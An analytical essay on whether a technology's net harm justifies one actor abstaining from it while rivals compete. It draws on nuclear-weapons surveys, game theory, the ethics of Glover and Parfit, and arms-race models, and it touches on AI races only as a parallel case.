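# Whether a technology's net harm justifies abstaining from it under strategic competition

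## What does it mean for a technology to be net harmful, and who could abstain?

Some technologies probably leave the world worse off than it would be without them. Nuclear weapons are the usual example, and many people who work on artificial intelligence fear that its most advanced forms will be another. A country or company that believes a technology is harmful in this sense may still have reason to acquire it, because its rivals may build it anyway, and being the only one without it could be worse than having it. Strategists and philosophers argued over this problem throughout the nuclear age, mostly in debates about unilateral disarmament, and the same arguments now recur in debates about whether anyone can safely slow down AI.

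The net social value of a technology is the total good minus the total harm that its existence brings to everyone it affects, compared with a world without it. A technology is net harmful when this value is negative. Abstaining means not developing, or not keeping, a technology that one could have.

A person can wish that nobody had invented the atomic bomb and still think that their own country should have it. Many Americans seem to hold roughly this view. In YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely the US...*, a survey of 1,148 adult citizens in autumn 2025, 69% thought nuclear weapons were making the world more dangerous and 9% thought safer. Yet only 12% wanted nuclear-armed countries to disarm regardless of what others did, while 56% wanted them to disarm only if all did. NATO (2026) similarly supports the worldwide, verifiable elimination of nuclear weapons,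 but declares in the same statement that "as long as nuclear weapons exist, NATO will remain a nuclear alliance."

There is no contradiction in this, since the wish and the policy answer different questions.

### Four comparisons

Arguments about harmful technologies tend to slide between four comparisons:

1. **Existence:** the world with the technology against the world without it.
2. **All or none:** every capable actor builds it, against nobody builds it.
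3. **One actor:** a single actor builds it, against that same actor abstains.
4. **More or less:** somewhat more of the technology against somewhat less.

A technology's net social value depends only on whether the world is better with it in existence than if it had never existed. This differs from comparing a world where everyone has the technology with one where no one does. If every nuclear state dismantled its warheads tomorrow, physicists would still know how to make them, and each government would have to worry about who was quietly rebuilding. A decision-maker acting alone faces only a third comparison, between having the technology and going without it while others have it. Jens Stoltenberg made this comparison explicitly when he was NATO's secretary general. In a Munich speech that the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported in *Stoltenberg*, he said that a world where Russia, China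 and North Korea have nuclear weapons and NATO has none "is not a safer world". He could be right about that even if the invention of the bomb was a disaster.

Small changes in wording can lead people to make a different comparison. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views on whether use of atomic...* (2025) reports that 26% of Americans said the *development* of nuclear weapons has made the United States safer, and 47% said less safe. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Do Nukes Make the US Safer?* reports that 47% said the American nuclear *arsenal* makes the country safer, and 9% said less safe. The two surveys offered different answer options, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of wording. But we would expect a near-reversal if people took the first question to be about the existence of nuclear weapons and the second to be about their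 own country's possession of them.

Another problem is that people treat evidence about having less of a technology as evidence about having none. In the YouGov survey, 49% of Americans approved of cutting the US nuclear stockpile and 25% disapproved, but they split evenly, 39% to 39%, on dismantling all of it. NATO has cut its land-based nuclear stockpile by over 90% since the height of the Cold War and remains a nuclear alliance. The Arms Control Association's *UK Downsizes Its Nuclear Arsenal* (2015) describes a parliamentary debate in which the British defence secretary, Michael Fallon, complained that Britain's warhead reductions had not encouraged states seeking nuclear weapons to stop trying. Even if he was right, this would show little about what full disarmament would do, because a country that reduces its arsenal can still destroy an attacker's cities until it gives up its last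 warhead.

Few studies measure two of these comparisons on the same people, and the best attempt concerns social media rather than weapons. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. The students first stated how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as before. Active users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The students then considered a mass deactivation covering all participating students at their university, themselves included, which would go ahead if the researchers could recruit two-thirds of the students there. The average user was willing to pay $24 for such a deactivation of TikTok and $6 for one of Instagram.

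The algebra behind this carries over to weapons. Write u(1, X) for what a person gets from using a product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) for what that person gets from going without while those others carry on. Set the value of a world where nobody uses it, u(0, 0), at zero. Then, with p as the price:

- value of using it, given that others do = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)
- value of its existence to a user = u(1, X) − p

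The two differ by u(0, X), the utility of a lone abstainer. If abstainers suffer when others use the product, u(0, X) is negative, and subtracting it makes the product look valuable. If the TikTok averages are taken at face value, u(0, X) is about −$79 (55 = −24 + 79), so most of students' apparent gain from TikTok was relief from being the only one not on it.

I would treat these figures with some caution. Barely half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those in the Instagram survey put the chance that the mass deactivation would really happen at about 45%. Even a successful deactivation would have left many users online, so the experiment only approximates a world without the platform. However, the same procedure gave a large positive value for map and navigation apps, which suggests that the method doesn't produce negative values for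 every product. I think the safest conclusion is that people's eagerness to acquire a product is poor evidence that its existence is good for them. Bursztyn and colleagues add that sellers can profit by making life worse for people who go without their product.

### Whose good, and whose harm

Net social value includes the effects on everyone, including people not yet born, but hardly anyone who decides about a technology considers all of them. A company's directors consider its profits and survival, and a government considers mainly the safety and power of its own citizens. The Pew Research Center figures show how much a judgement can depend on whose safety is considered. 64% of Republicans said that the development of nuclear weapons had made the world less safe, but they split almost evenly on whether it had made the United States safer (38%) or less safe (37%).

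People alive today can also have different interests from their descendants. In the British debate, the Scottish National Party's Angus Robertson objected to nuclear weapons partly because of the environmental damage they would do "for generations to come". Those generations have no vote on the matter. The conflict also arises with AI. A commenter on the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that the early arrival of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work) might save someone now living from dying of old age. Such a person could rationally accept a gamble that looks terrible for everyone who might live later.

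A thing can benefit its owner but be useless to the community as a whole. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, gives the example of a community where everyone holds the same claims to next year's corn, worth 200 units if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad. One person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. He sells his claims on the bad harvest, which he knows are worthless, and uses the money to buy 133 more units of the good one. If everyone learns the news at once, however, prices adjust, nobody can profit by trading, and everyone ends up with the corn they started with. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, even though any one member would pay a lot to have it alone.

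Hirshleifer's result holds most clearly when people can only trade. If they can also change what they plant in response to a forecast, public knowledge of it has social value, though the private reward for secret knowledge is still too large. A weapon is a worse case than a forecast because its owner's gains from threatening others come at their expense, and making it also uses up resources.

### Ways of holding back

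Abstaining and its weaker relatives come in several kinds, and they leave an actor in quite different positions if a rival carries on.

An actor that never develops a technology saves the whole cost, but also lacks the expertise to catch up quickly. Giving up a technology one already has is different, because the knowledge usually stays behind. Ukraine is the example that worries other governments: as ODUMUNC's *Restoring the credibility of NATO's nuclear deterrent*, a briefing for a student Model United Nations, recounts, it gave up its nuclear arsenal in the 1990s and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. (Whether the weapons would have prevented this is a separate matter.)

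An actor that slows its programme gives up less than one that stops, and the effect of slowing depends heavily on how large a lead the actor had to begin with. An actor can also develop a technology without deploying it. States do this with nuclear weapons when they build warheads and don't fire them, which is so normal that people forget it is a form of restraint. Some people doubt this would be possible with superintelligence, because building it and deploying it might be the same act.

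Any of these can be unilateral restraint, undertaken without a binding promise that rivals will do the same, or mutual restraint, which all the main rivals practise by treaty or tacit reciprocity. A slogan such as "stop building it" doesn't specify what kind of stopping its author wants or who else has to stop.

### Building as a game

Game theory can show compactly how one side's best choice depends on the other's. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple model in which two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build nuclear weapons. Building lowers a country's payoff by 1. A country that builds can take 2 from one that does not. If both build, there is a standoff, and each loses 1 and gains nothing. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

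| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **A builds** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets +1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by holding back. Building is therefore better for A by 1 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides build and get −1, although both would get 0 if neither built.

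The table shows the results of the earlier comparisons. Each country gets −1 if both build and 0 if neither does, so comparing all with none favours none. Comparing one actor's options means comparing the two rows within a single column, which favours building in either column. Whether building is harmful also depends on the standpoint, because whenever a country switches to building, it gains 1, its rival loses 2, and the two together lose 1.

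Small changes to the payoffs produce a different game. Suppose a lone builder still inflicts a loss of 2 but captures only ½, because the fighting destroys the rest. Building alone now yields −½, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint. Holding back alone is still the worst outcome, at −2. Each side therefore prefers to hold back if the other does, and to build if the other builds. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who surround a stag. In the version Oye (1985) gives in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the hunters eat well if they all cooperate, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and those who stayed get nothing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this game a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* and apply it to the race for superintelligence.

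A's better choice depends on how confident it is that B will hold back. Let q be the probability A assigns to that. Holding back gives A an expected payoff of −2(1 − q), and building gives −½q − (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above two-thirds. With these payoffs, two countries that would both be content without the weapon will still build it if each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is building.

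Two more games are easy to mistake for these. In deadlock, both sides prefer the race to mutual restraint, so a bargain to hold back would benefit neither. In harmony, each side prefers to hold back regardless of what the other does, so neither needs a bargain. The next table gives one country's payoffs in all four games. For deadlock, building brings a benefit of 1 instead of a cost, perhaps in jobs or prestige. For harmony, the cost of building rises to 5.

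| Game | Neither builds | It alone builds | Both build | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | −½ | −1 | −2 |
| Deadlock | 0 | +3 | +1 | −2 |
| Harmony | 0 | −3 | −5 | −2 |

An outside observer would see two countries building the technology whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma, this deadlock or a stag hunt without trust, but the remedies have little in common. A prisoner's dilemma played once calls for an agreement with penalties, since each side would cheat if it could. In a stag hunt, good enough evidence that the other side is holding back would be enough. In deadlock, nothing helps until at least one side's preferences change. Oye therefore advises analysts who see conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why two states missed a common interest. He took this advice from Wagner (1983), who argued in *The Theory of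 Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict.

Public statements don't help much in telling whether a country is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. NATO says it wants a world without nuclear weapons but will stay armed until then. A country in a stag hunt would say this, but a country in a prisoner's dilemma could say it just as sincerely, since it too prefers a world where nobody is armed to one where everybody is. The two would act differently only if all their rivals disarmed first, in which case the country in the stag hunt would disarm too and the other would keep its weapons.

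## Does net harm settle whether one actor should abstain?

Arguing that a country or company shouldn't build a technology because it would do more harm than good requires a further premise, that abstaining would leave the world with less of the technology or leave it in better hands. This premise is obviously true if only one country can build the technology, but if a rival can build it too, the premise is a prediction about the rival and can be false.

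The usual reply, "they will build it anyway", is also incomplete. Even if the prediction is right, it gives a country reason to build a technology only if the world is better when both sides have it than when the rival alone does. That may be true of a weapon that deters attack, but it isn't true of every technology.

### A rule for the decision

The two-country games described earlier took the rival's choice as fixed. In practice a rival may watch what the other side does and adjust. Let r1 be the chance that the rival builds if the country builds, and r0 the chance that the rival builds if the country abstains. The country should then compare two sums:

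- value of building = r1 × (both have it) + (1 − r1) × (only the country has it)
- value of abstaining = r0 × (only the rival has it) + (1 − r0) × (no one has it)

The difference between r1 and r0 is the part of the rival's response that concerns whether it builds at all. The values in brackets measure the good of everyone, not just the country's own citizens, because the moral arguments below are about everyone's good.

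Take two invented cases. In both, r1 is 0.9 and a world where no one has the technology scores 0.

| | Both have it | Only the country has it | Only the rival has it | No one has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | −10 | −8 | −15 | 0 |
| Case B | −20 | −15 | −15 | 0 |

Case A might describe a weapon that a ruthless rival would use for conquest if nobody could retaliate. Building is worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−8) = −9.8. Abstaining is worth −15 × r0, so it is better only if r0 is below 9.8/15, or about 65%. If the rival's chance of building stays at 90%, abstaining is worth −13.5, so building is better even though every outcome with the technology is bad. Abstaining would be better only if it cut the rival's chance of building by more than about 25 percentage points.

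Case B might describe research on a dangerous pathogen, where every extra laboratory adds another chance of a leak. Building is now worth 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−15) = −19.5. Abstaining is worth −15 if the rival is certain to build, and more if it isn't. An actor in Case B can therefore agree that the rival will build anyway and still reasonably abstain.

So whether one actor should abstain from a technology depends on how the rival responds and how much harm a second builder adds or prevents. Neither the technology's net harm nor the certainty that a rival will go ahead settles the question.

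The arithmetic also shows which evidence matters. In Case A the answer hardly depends on r1: the point below which r0 must fall is 53% if r1 is zero and 67% if r1 is one. It depends heavily on r0. But people who say that a rival will never stop usually point to how hard the rival is working now, while their own side is working hard too, and that is evidence about r1. It is evidence about r0 only to the extent that the rival has reasons of its own to build, beyond the fear of falling behind. (Restraint could even raise the rival's chance of building, if the rival sees an opening to get ahead, in which case r0 is larger than r1.)

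Another weak point in Case A is the judgement that the rival would be a much worse sole owner than the country itself. Most countries believe this of their rivals. Suppose the rival makes the mirror-image estimates, −8 if it alone builds and −15 if only the other side does, and each side expects the other to build with 90% probability regardless of its own choice. Both will then build and get −10, when they could have had 0 by both abstaining. Each side's choice follows from its estimates, but since both are supposed to be counting everyone's good, at least one is wrong about who would be the safer owner.

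### "If I don't, someone else will"

Individuals use a version of the same argument, often called the replaceability argument, about their own work. They reason that taking a job makes the world no worse if someone else would do it anyway. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined this and several related excuses. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly says that another scientist will take the job if he refuses.

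Glover, then a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that if this argument excuses the scientist, it also seems to excuse a hired killer or someone who runs a gas chamber, since someone else will always be willing to do the job. Most people won't take the argument seriously in those cases. But Glover thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute, because the consequences seem to be the same whoever does the job.

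Glover answered by looking more closely at the consequences. A scientist who turns the job down can look for useful work instead, whereas the person who replaces him might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle may slightly change how colleagues see the field, and it lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job meaning to do it badly, he will have to pretend for years, and habits of deceit are hard to confine to one part of life. Glover conceded that these side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might, on balance, do better to accept.

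People who abstain are also replaced less completely than the argument assumes. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn criticises the argument's use in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He points out that many firms hire every qualified person they can find rather than filling a fixed number of posts, so a person who refuses a job leaves the firm one worker short.

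The argument is weaker still when a country makes it. If the scientist refuses the job and someone else accepts, there is still one weapons scientist in the post, so his choice seems to make no difference. Countries don't compete to fill a single post. If the rival builds anyway, the country's choice decides whether the world has one arsenal or two, a difference that is for the better in Case A and for the worse in Case B.

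Besides, "it makes no difference" is not a reason to do anything. The scientist has a salary to tip the balance. A government that wants to spend billions on a weapon needs a positive reason, such as that its own arsenal would deter the rival's, and once it offers that reason it is claiming that its choice does make a difference. (AI companies tend to do the same when they say that they would be more careful than whoever took their place.)

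### What if everyone did that?

Glover didn't think it helped to ask what would happen if every scientist reasoned as this one does. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who had argued that the answer depends on how one describes the act. If everyone worked on chemical weapons, the result would be alarming. But the scientist is considering working on them only when an equally qualified person would otherwise do it, and if everyone did only that, the result would be about the same as if no one did. Once the description includes all the relevant facts, asking what would happen if everyone did the act gives the same answer as asking what this one act would bring about.

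Some philosophers tried to avoid this by forbidding people to count certain facts about what others will do. Glover objected that those facts can be the important ones. He imagined a state in a balance of terror that ignores how other states will react and disarms because it reasons that everyone ought to. If the other states keep their weapons, they may destroy it. We make the same mistake if we decide whether *one* actor should build a technology by comparing a world where everyone builds it with a world where no one does.

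An appeal to fairness is somewhat stronger. If others are holding back and a country benefits from their restraint, it seems unfair for that country to build. Lyons compared such cases to helping to push a car uphill. Glover accepted that it is unfair to stop pushing, because the others then have to push harder, but he saw nothing unfair in staying at home during an election that one's party will win anyway, since this puts no extra burden on other voters. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course at Pomona College, includes the reasonable reply that people who care about fairness think shirking is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. Either way, fairness gives a country a reason to do its part in mutual restraint but no reason to go first, because until others hold back, it has no restraint to take advantage of.

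Glover thought that people underrate what he called spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others do it, and the effect feeds on itself. In a run on a currency, the fewer people buy it, the less confidence others have in it, so still fewer buy. If restraint works like this, one country's decision to hold back could matter far more than it first seems. In the rule's terms, a spiral of restraint would put r0 well below r1. But Glover admitted that people often can't tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, and a country can't assume one will happen just because it would be convenient.

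### Harm that several builders do together

Another common excuse is that one's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered it with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's meal. Some of them then have moral doubts, so on the second raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and no villager could notice the loss of one, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody. But the villagers have lost as much lunch as before. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person should count the fraction they contributed, even if nobody could notice it. A supplier of weapon parts can't escape blame by pointing out how few it supplied.

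In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two people, X and Y, who shoot a third person at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither X nor Y makes the outcome worse by firing. If only the effects of single acts counted, neither would have done anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. He proposes that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

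Parfit soon withdrew this principle. It would seem to give a strong argument against building, since two countries whose arsenals could each destroy the world would be like the two gunmen, and neither could excuse itself by pointing to the other. But in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He now thought that other people's choices are simply part of the circumstances when someone asks what *I* should do, but are open when they ask what *we* should do. Two people can therefore each do the best they can, given what the other does, while together they do something wrong. Two countries that both build in Case A could be in this position. Parfit added that blame is a separate matter, which depends on what each intended and had reason to believe.

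The same draft has a helpful picture. Imagine a map on which better outcomes are higher ground. When several people have together ended up somewhere bad, each of them may be in one of three positions:

- On a slope, a person can improve things by moving alone. Case B is like this. If both countries have the technology the outcome is −20; if one gives it up, −15; if both do, 0.
- In a flat valley, moving alone changes nothing, but it does no harm either. Case B would become a flat valley if the second builder added nothing, so that the outcome was −15 whether one country built or both did.
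- On a lower peak, moving alone makes things worse. In Case A, a country that gives up the technology while its rival keeps it moves the world from −10 to −15.

Parfit argued that people in a flat valley, where acting alone changes nothing, ought to make the better choice if there is the slightest chance that enough others will too, since they lose nothing by trying. This reverses the conclusion of the replaceability argument. If a country's building really made no difference when the rival builds, the country should abstain in case the rival doesn't build. It would need some assurance about the rival first only on a lower peak, where abstaining alone makes things worse.

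Parfit's work also offers what may be the best moral case for building. In another of his examples, X has tricked someone into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a second person's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit says that Y should do it, and that X is the real murderer. A government that builds a terrible weapon to protect its people from a rival's could claim to be in Y's position. But the example works because the victim has already drunk the poison and Y can't save him. A rival that is still deciding whether to build, and is watching what the other side does, hasn't yet done the harm, so the government's claim is much more convincing once the rival has the weapon.

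Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people shouldn't ignore tiny harms to large numbers of people, but finds his three main arguments for this highly questionable. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, looks for a position between counting only the difference an act makes and condemning people for merely belonging to a group that does harm. Petersson suggests that each gunman may act wrongly because his shot tends to cause the death, even though the victim would have died without it, but claims only that Parfit's examples support this view better than they support guilt by membership. If this view is true, the decision rule omits a country's reason not to be among the causes of a catastrophe, even one it couldn't prevent. It is hard to say how much weight that reason should have against other people's safety.

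Parfit points out that a nuclear engineer would be badly wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, because the stakes are so high and a reactor has many parts that run the same risk every day. Similarly, a country shouldn't dismiss the possibility that its restraint will have a small influence on a rival, but it shouldn't exaggerate that influence either. If r0 would otherwise be 90% in Case A, then lowering it by one percentage point is worth 0.15, and the country would need 3.7 to make up for what it loses by abstaining.

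### Things that no one may make

Some people would reject the whole calculation. They think it is wrong to make certain things, whatever anyone else does, so r0 doesn't matter to them. Net harm isn't really their reason either, since they would refuse to make a forbidden weapon even if it would save lives on balance.

Glover discussed a moderate form of this view, which he named after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person can at least refuse to take part in lies. Lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not with that person's help. On this view, people are responsible for their own actions in a way that they aren't for the actions of others. Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, gave an example that challenges both sides. A traveller arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty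 captives. They offer to release nineteen if he will shoot the other one himself. Williams denied that accepting is *obviously* right, though he didn't say that the traveller should refuse. In Williams's view, someone who treats his horror at killing as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against the benefits has lost part of his integrity.

Glover wasn't persuaded. People sometimes decide on reflection that a moral feeling is mistaken, without losing their integrity. The principle also depends on the disputed belief that doing harm is worse than letting the same harm happen. Above all, he thought that a person who keeps his hands clean in such a case leaves other people worse off.

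That last objection applies more strongly to governments than to scientists, because a scientist who refuses a weapons job mostly risks his own career. If a government refuses to build in Case A and its rival won't respond, the expected outcome is worse by 3.7, and most of the people who bear this loss had no part in the decision.

However, a country that decides by consequences can persuade itself to do almost anything if it thinks badly enough of its rival. Suppose that in Case A it comes to see the rival's monopoly as twice as bad, at −30. Abstaining is then better only if r0 is below 33%, down from 65%. Governments easily think the worst of their enemies, and the people who run their weapons programmes have an interest in encouraging this. A flat prohibition protects against this kind of reasoning, even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

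Anyone who defends absolute prohibitions must decide which acts to prohibit. Glover objected that if people answer every "it makes no difference" with a new absolute rule, they will need a great many rules, from never working on chemical weapons to never missing an election, and will have no principle for choosing them. A few general rules, such as one against killing the innocent, would be better, but he thought nobody had yet worked out such a system or said what to do when its rules conflict. Nuclear weapons raise a further difficulty because a state may build them in the hope of never killing anyone. Philosophers disagreed about this in the debate over disarmament.

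Glover admired people who refuse without agreeing with them. He noticed that refusals can have good effects that the person refusing never calculated, and wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

### If someone will build it eventually

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture gives a broader reason to doubt that abstaining can do any good. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the idea that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development doesn't cease. If it is true, r0 is close to 100% over a long enough period for any physically possible technology.

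This would matter less than it seems to. In Case B the country should abstain even if r0 is 100%. The conjecture also includes no dates. A capability that someone will obtain within a thousand years may not be obtained by anyone in the next fifty, and a government choosing what to build this decade mostly needs to know about the next fifty. The conjecture doesn't imply that every country will have the technology, or have it in large quantities. Some people also doubt the general idea. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston argues that talk of unstoppable AI is just the latest version of an old and misleading belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people have started work on it.

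Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, still argued for trying to influence technology. He proposed what he called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Even if people can't prevent a technology forever, they may be able to change when it arrives and what defences exist by then. One of his examples is microscopic robots that copy themselves and could consume the living world. He thought these would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against them, so there would probably be a dangerous period before the defence was ready. Building the defence sooner or delaying the robots would shorten that period.

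Timing can change the answer in Case A. Suppose the rival is certain to build eventually, so abstaining is worth −15 and building, at −9.8, looks clearly better. Now suppose the country's restraint also delays the rival by ten years, and in that time researchers develop a defence that reduces the harm of the rival's monopoly to −9. Abstaining is now slightly better than building straight away, even though the rival still builds. For abstaining to be better, the delay would have to reduce that harm by more than a third.

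Whether net harm justifies abstaining depends on whether the rival would slow down too, and whether someone would use the extra time to build a defence against the technology. If the rival works at the same speed regardless, a country that holds back only changes who gets the technology first, which is worse if that country is the more careful of the two.

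## How do arms races work, and when does one side's restraint slow the other?

When one country holds back, a rival that arms out of fear of it may slow down too, but a rival that arms to gain something, such as territory or prestige, may carry on at the same speed or use the opportunity to get ahead. Both kinds of rival build weapons and claim to be defending themselves, so a government often has to guess which it faces.

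Theories of arms races usually start from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response. The best-known account is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but states seldom have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough to do that could also threaten Germany's colonies and trade, so Germany had reason to worry whatever Britain intended.

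Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would be no less safe but would have wasted its money. Its author therefore favoured building. He never mentioned the case in which neither country built, so in effect he set r0, the chance that Russia would build if Britain abstained, at 100%.

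### What makes the dilemma better or worse

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. If one dollar of defence spending can offset more than one dollar of attack spending, arms races tend to die down. When one side adds weapons, the other can restore its safety with a smaller addition. The first side then responds with a still smaller one, and both soon stop. A related question is whether a side gains by striking first with the forces it already has, which affects the chance that a crisis turns into a war.

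The other factor is whether anyone can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Fortresses can't be used to invade, so a state that relies on them threatens its neighbours very little. Many weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover the battlefield. Hitler built forts on his western border, which would help keep France out while he attacked elsewhere. Jervis accepts that no definition works in every case, but thinks people can often judge whether a weapon is *more* useful for attack or for defence.

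Together these give what he calls four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states can protect themselves only by threatening others | There is a dilemma, but states can often be safe at the same time |
| **They can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get some warning of it | Doubly stable |

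Jervis thinks most periods of history come closest to the top right of the table. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, but only because its leaders wrongly expected short wars that the attacker would win. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already had, they would have been in the doubly stable world.

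Nuclear weapons reverse some of these categories. Each side relies for protection on its second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A system that shields cities is therefore threatening, because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. Missiles on submarines are more reassuring. When Jervis wrote, they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they are little use for finding other submarines. Each side could build as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to match them. But he admits that this reasoning fails if leaders treat the number of missiles as a measure of national power, or believe they could fight a limited nuclear war.

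In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser points out how much these conditions vary. States never have a world government to protect them, but whether cooperation or competition is a good way to become safe depends on the time and place. A state that arms is therefore not necessarily paranoid or greedy. If attack is easy and the rival's aims are unknown, building weapons can be sensible even for a state that wants only safety. It stops being sensible when the rival's reaction takes away more safety than the weapons provide.

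### Frightened rivals and ambitious ones

In what Jervis calls the spiral model, two states that want only security frighten each other into building more and more weapons. Restraint should help here because it removes part of what the other side fears. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to change things in its favour and is looking for weakness, so restraint does harm by leading it to conclude that it can take more without a fight.

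People tend to apply the deterrence model to their rivals without noticing, because they know their own intentions are peaceful and assume everyone else knows it too. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." On this reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggression. By the late 1970s, Jervis reports, most American decision-makers accepted that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack.

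Mistaking an aggressor for a state that wants only security can be worse than the reverse. British leaders in the 1930s believed that mutual fear had helped to cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but Jervis judged that it helped to destroy Europe.

As Downs and Rocke note in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, the two sides may also be playing different games, so one can have the preferences of a stag hunt while its rival has those of deadlock.

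### Richardson's equations

Most real rivals are partly frightened and partly ambitious, and the English mathematician Lewis Richardson found a way to represent the mixture. As the political scientist James Fearon describes it, Richardson (1919) made each side's rate of building depend on the threat from the other side's arms and on its own population's resistance to the expense. The usual form of the equations adds a constant for grievance or ambition. For two countries that are alike:

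- growth of A's arms = k × (B's arms) − c × (A's arms) + g
- growth of B's arms = k × (A's arms) − c × (B's arms) + g

Here k is how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, c is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g is what it would add even if the other side had none. With c set to 1, a side's arms stop growing when they equal k times the other side's arms plus g. If k is less than 1, both sides settle at g/(1 − k).

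Two races can differ in what drives them. In the first, fear is important, and the reaction is 0.5 and the ambition is 10. In the second, ambition drives nearly all the arming, and the reaction is 0.1 and the ambition is 18.

| | Mostly fear (k = 0.5, g = 10) | Mostly ambition (k = 0.1, g = 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Level at which both sides settle | 20 | 20 |
| Rival's level if one side cuts to 10 and stays there | 15 | 19 |
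| Rival's level if one side cuts to zero and stays there | 10 | 18 |

In both races, each country has 20 units before either cuts, so an observer can't tell the races apart by arsenal size. If one country gives up its whole arsenal, its rival cuts by half in the first race but by only a tenth in the second. To tell which race it is, an observer would need to see how one side responds when the other changes its arsenal for reasons unrelated to the rivalry, such as a financial crisis.

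A country can lower its rival's arms without holding its own at a fixed level. Suppose A cuts its ambition from 10 to 4 in the first race but keeps reacting to B. A's arms settle at 12 and B's at 16. A's arms fall by 8, though its ambition fell by 6, because B's reduction allows A to reduce further. In the second race, the same cut in A's ambition lowers B's arms by only 0.6.

If the reaction is 1 or more, both arsenals grow without limit. The American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, recalls a forecast of this kind from a 1958 report, which estimated that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers. This might drive the West to build half a million missiles to destroy the Soviet ones, and so on. Wohlstetter points out that, at the prices of the time, half a million missiles would have cost more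 than the American national product. Governments want other things too, so they would have stopped long before that.

Fearon objects that the states in models like Richardson's react automatically and never decide anything. A real government may give up trying to match a large threat. Wohlstetter says this was Robert McNamara's main argument, as defence secretary, against a large system to shoot down Soviet missiles. A government may also build more when its rival cuts back, if victory now seems within reach. That is the danger in the deterrence model, and it amounts to a negative k.

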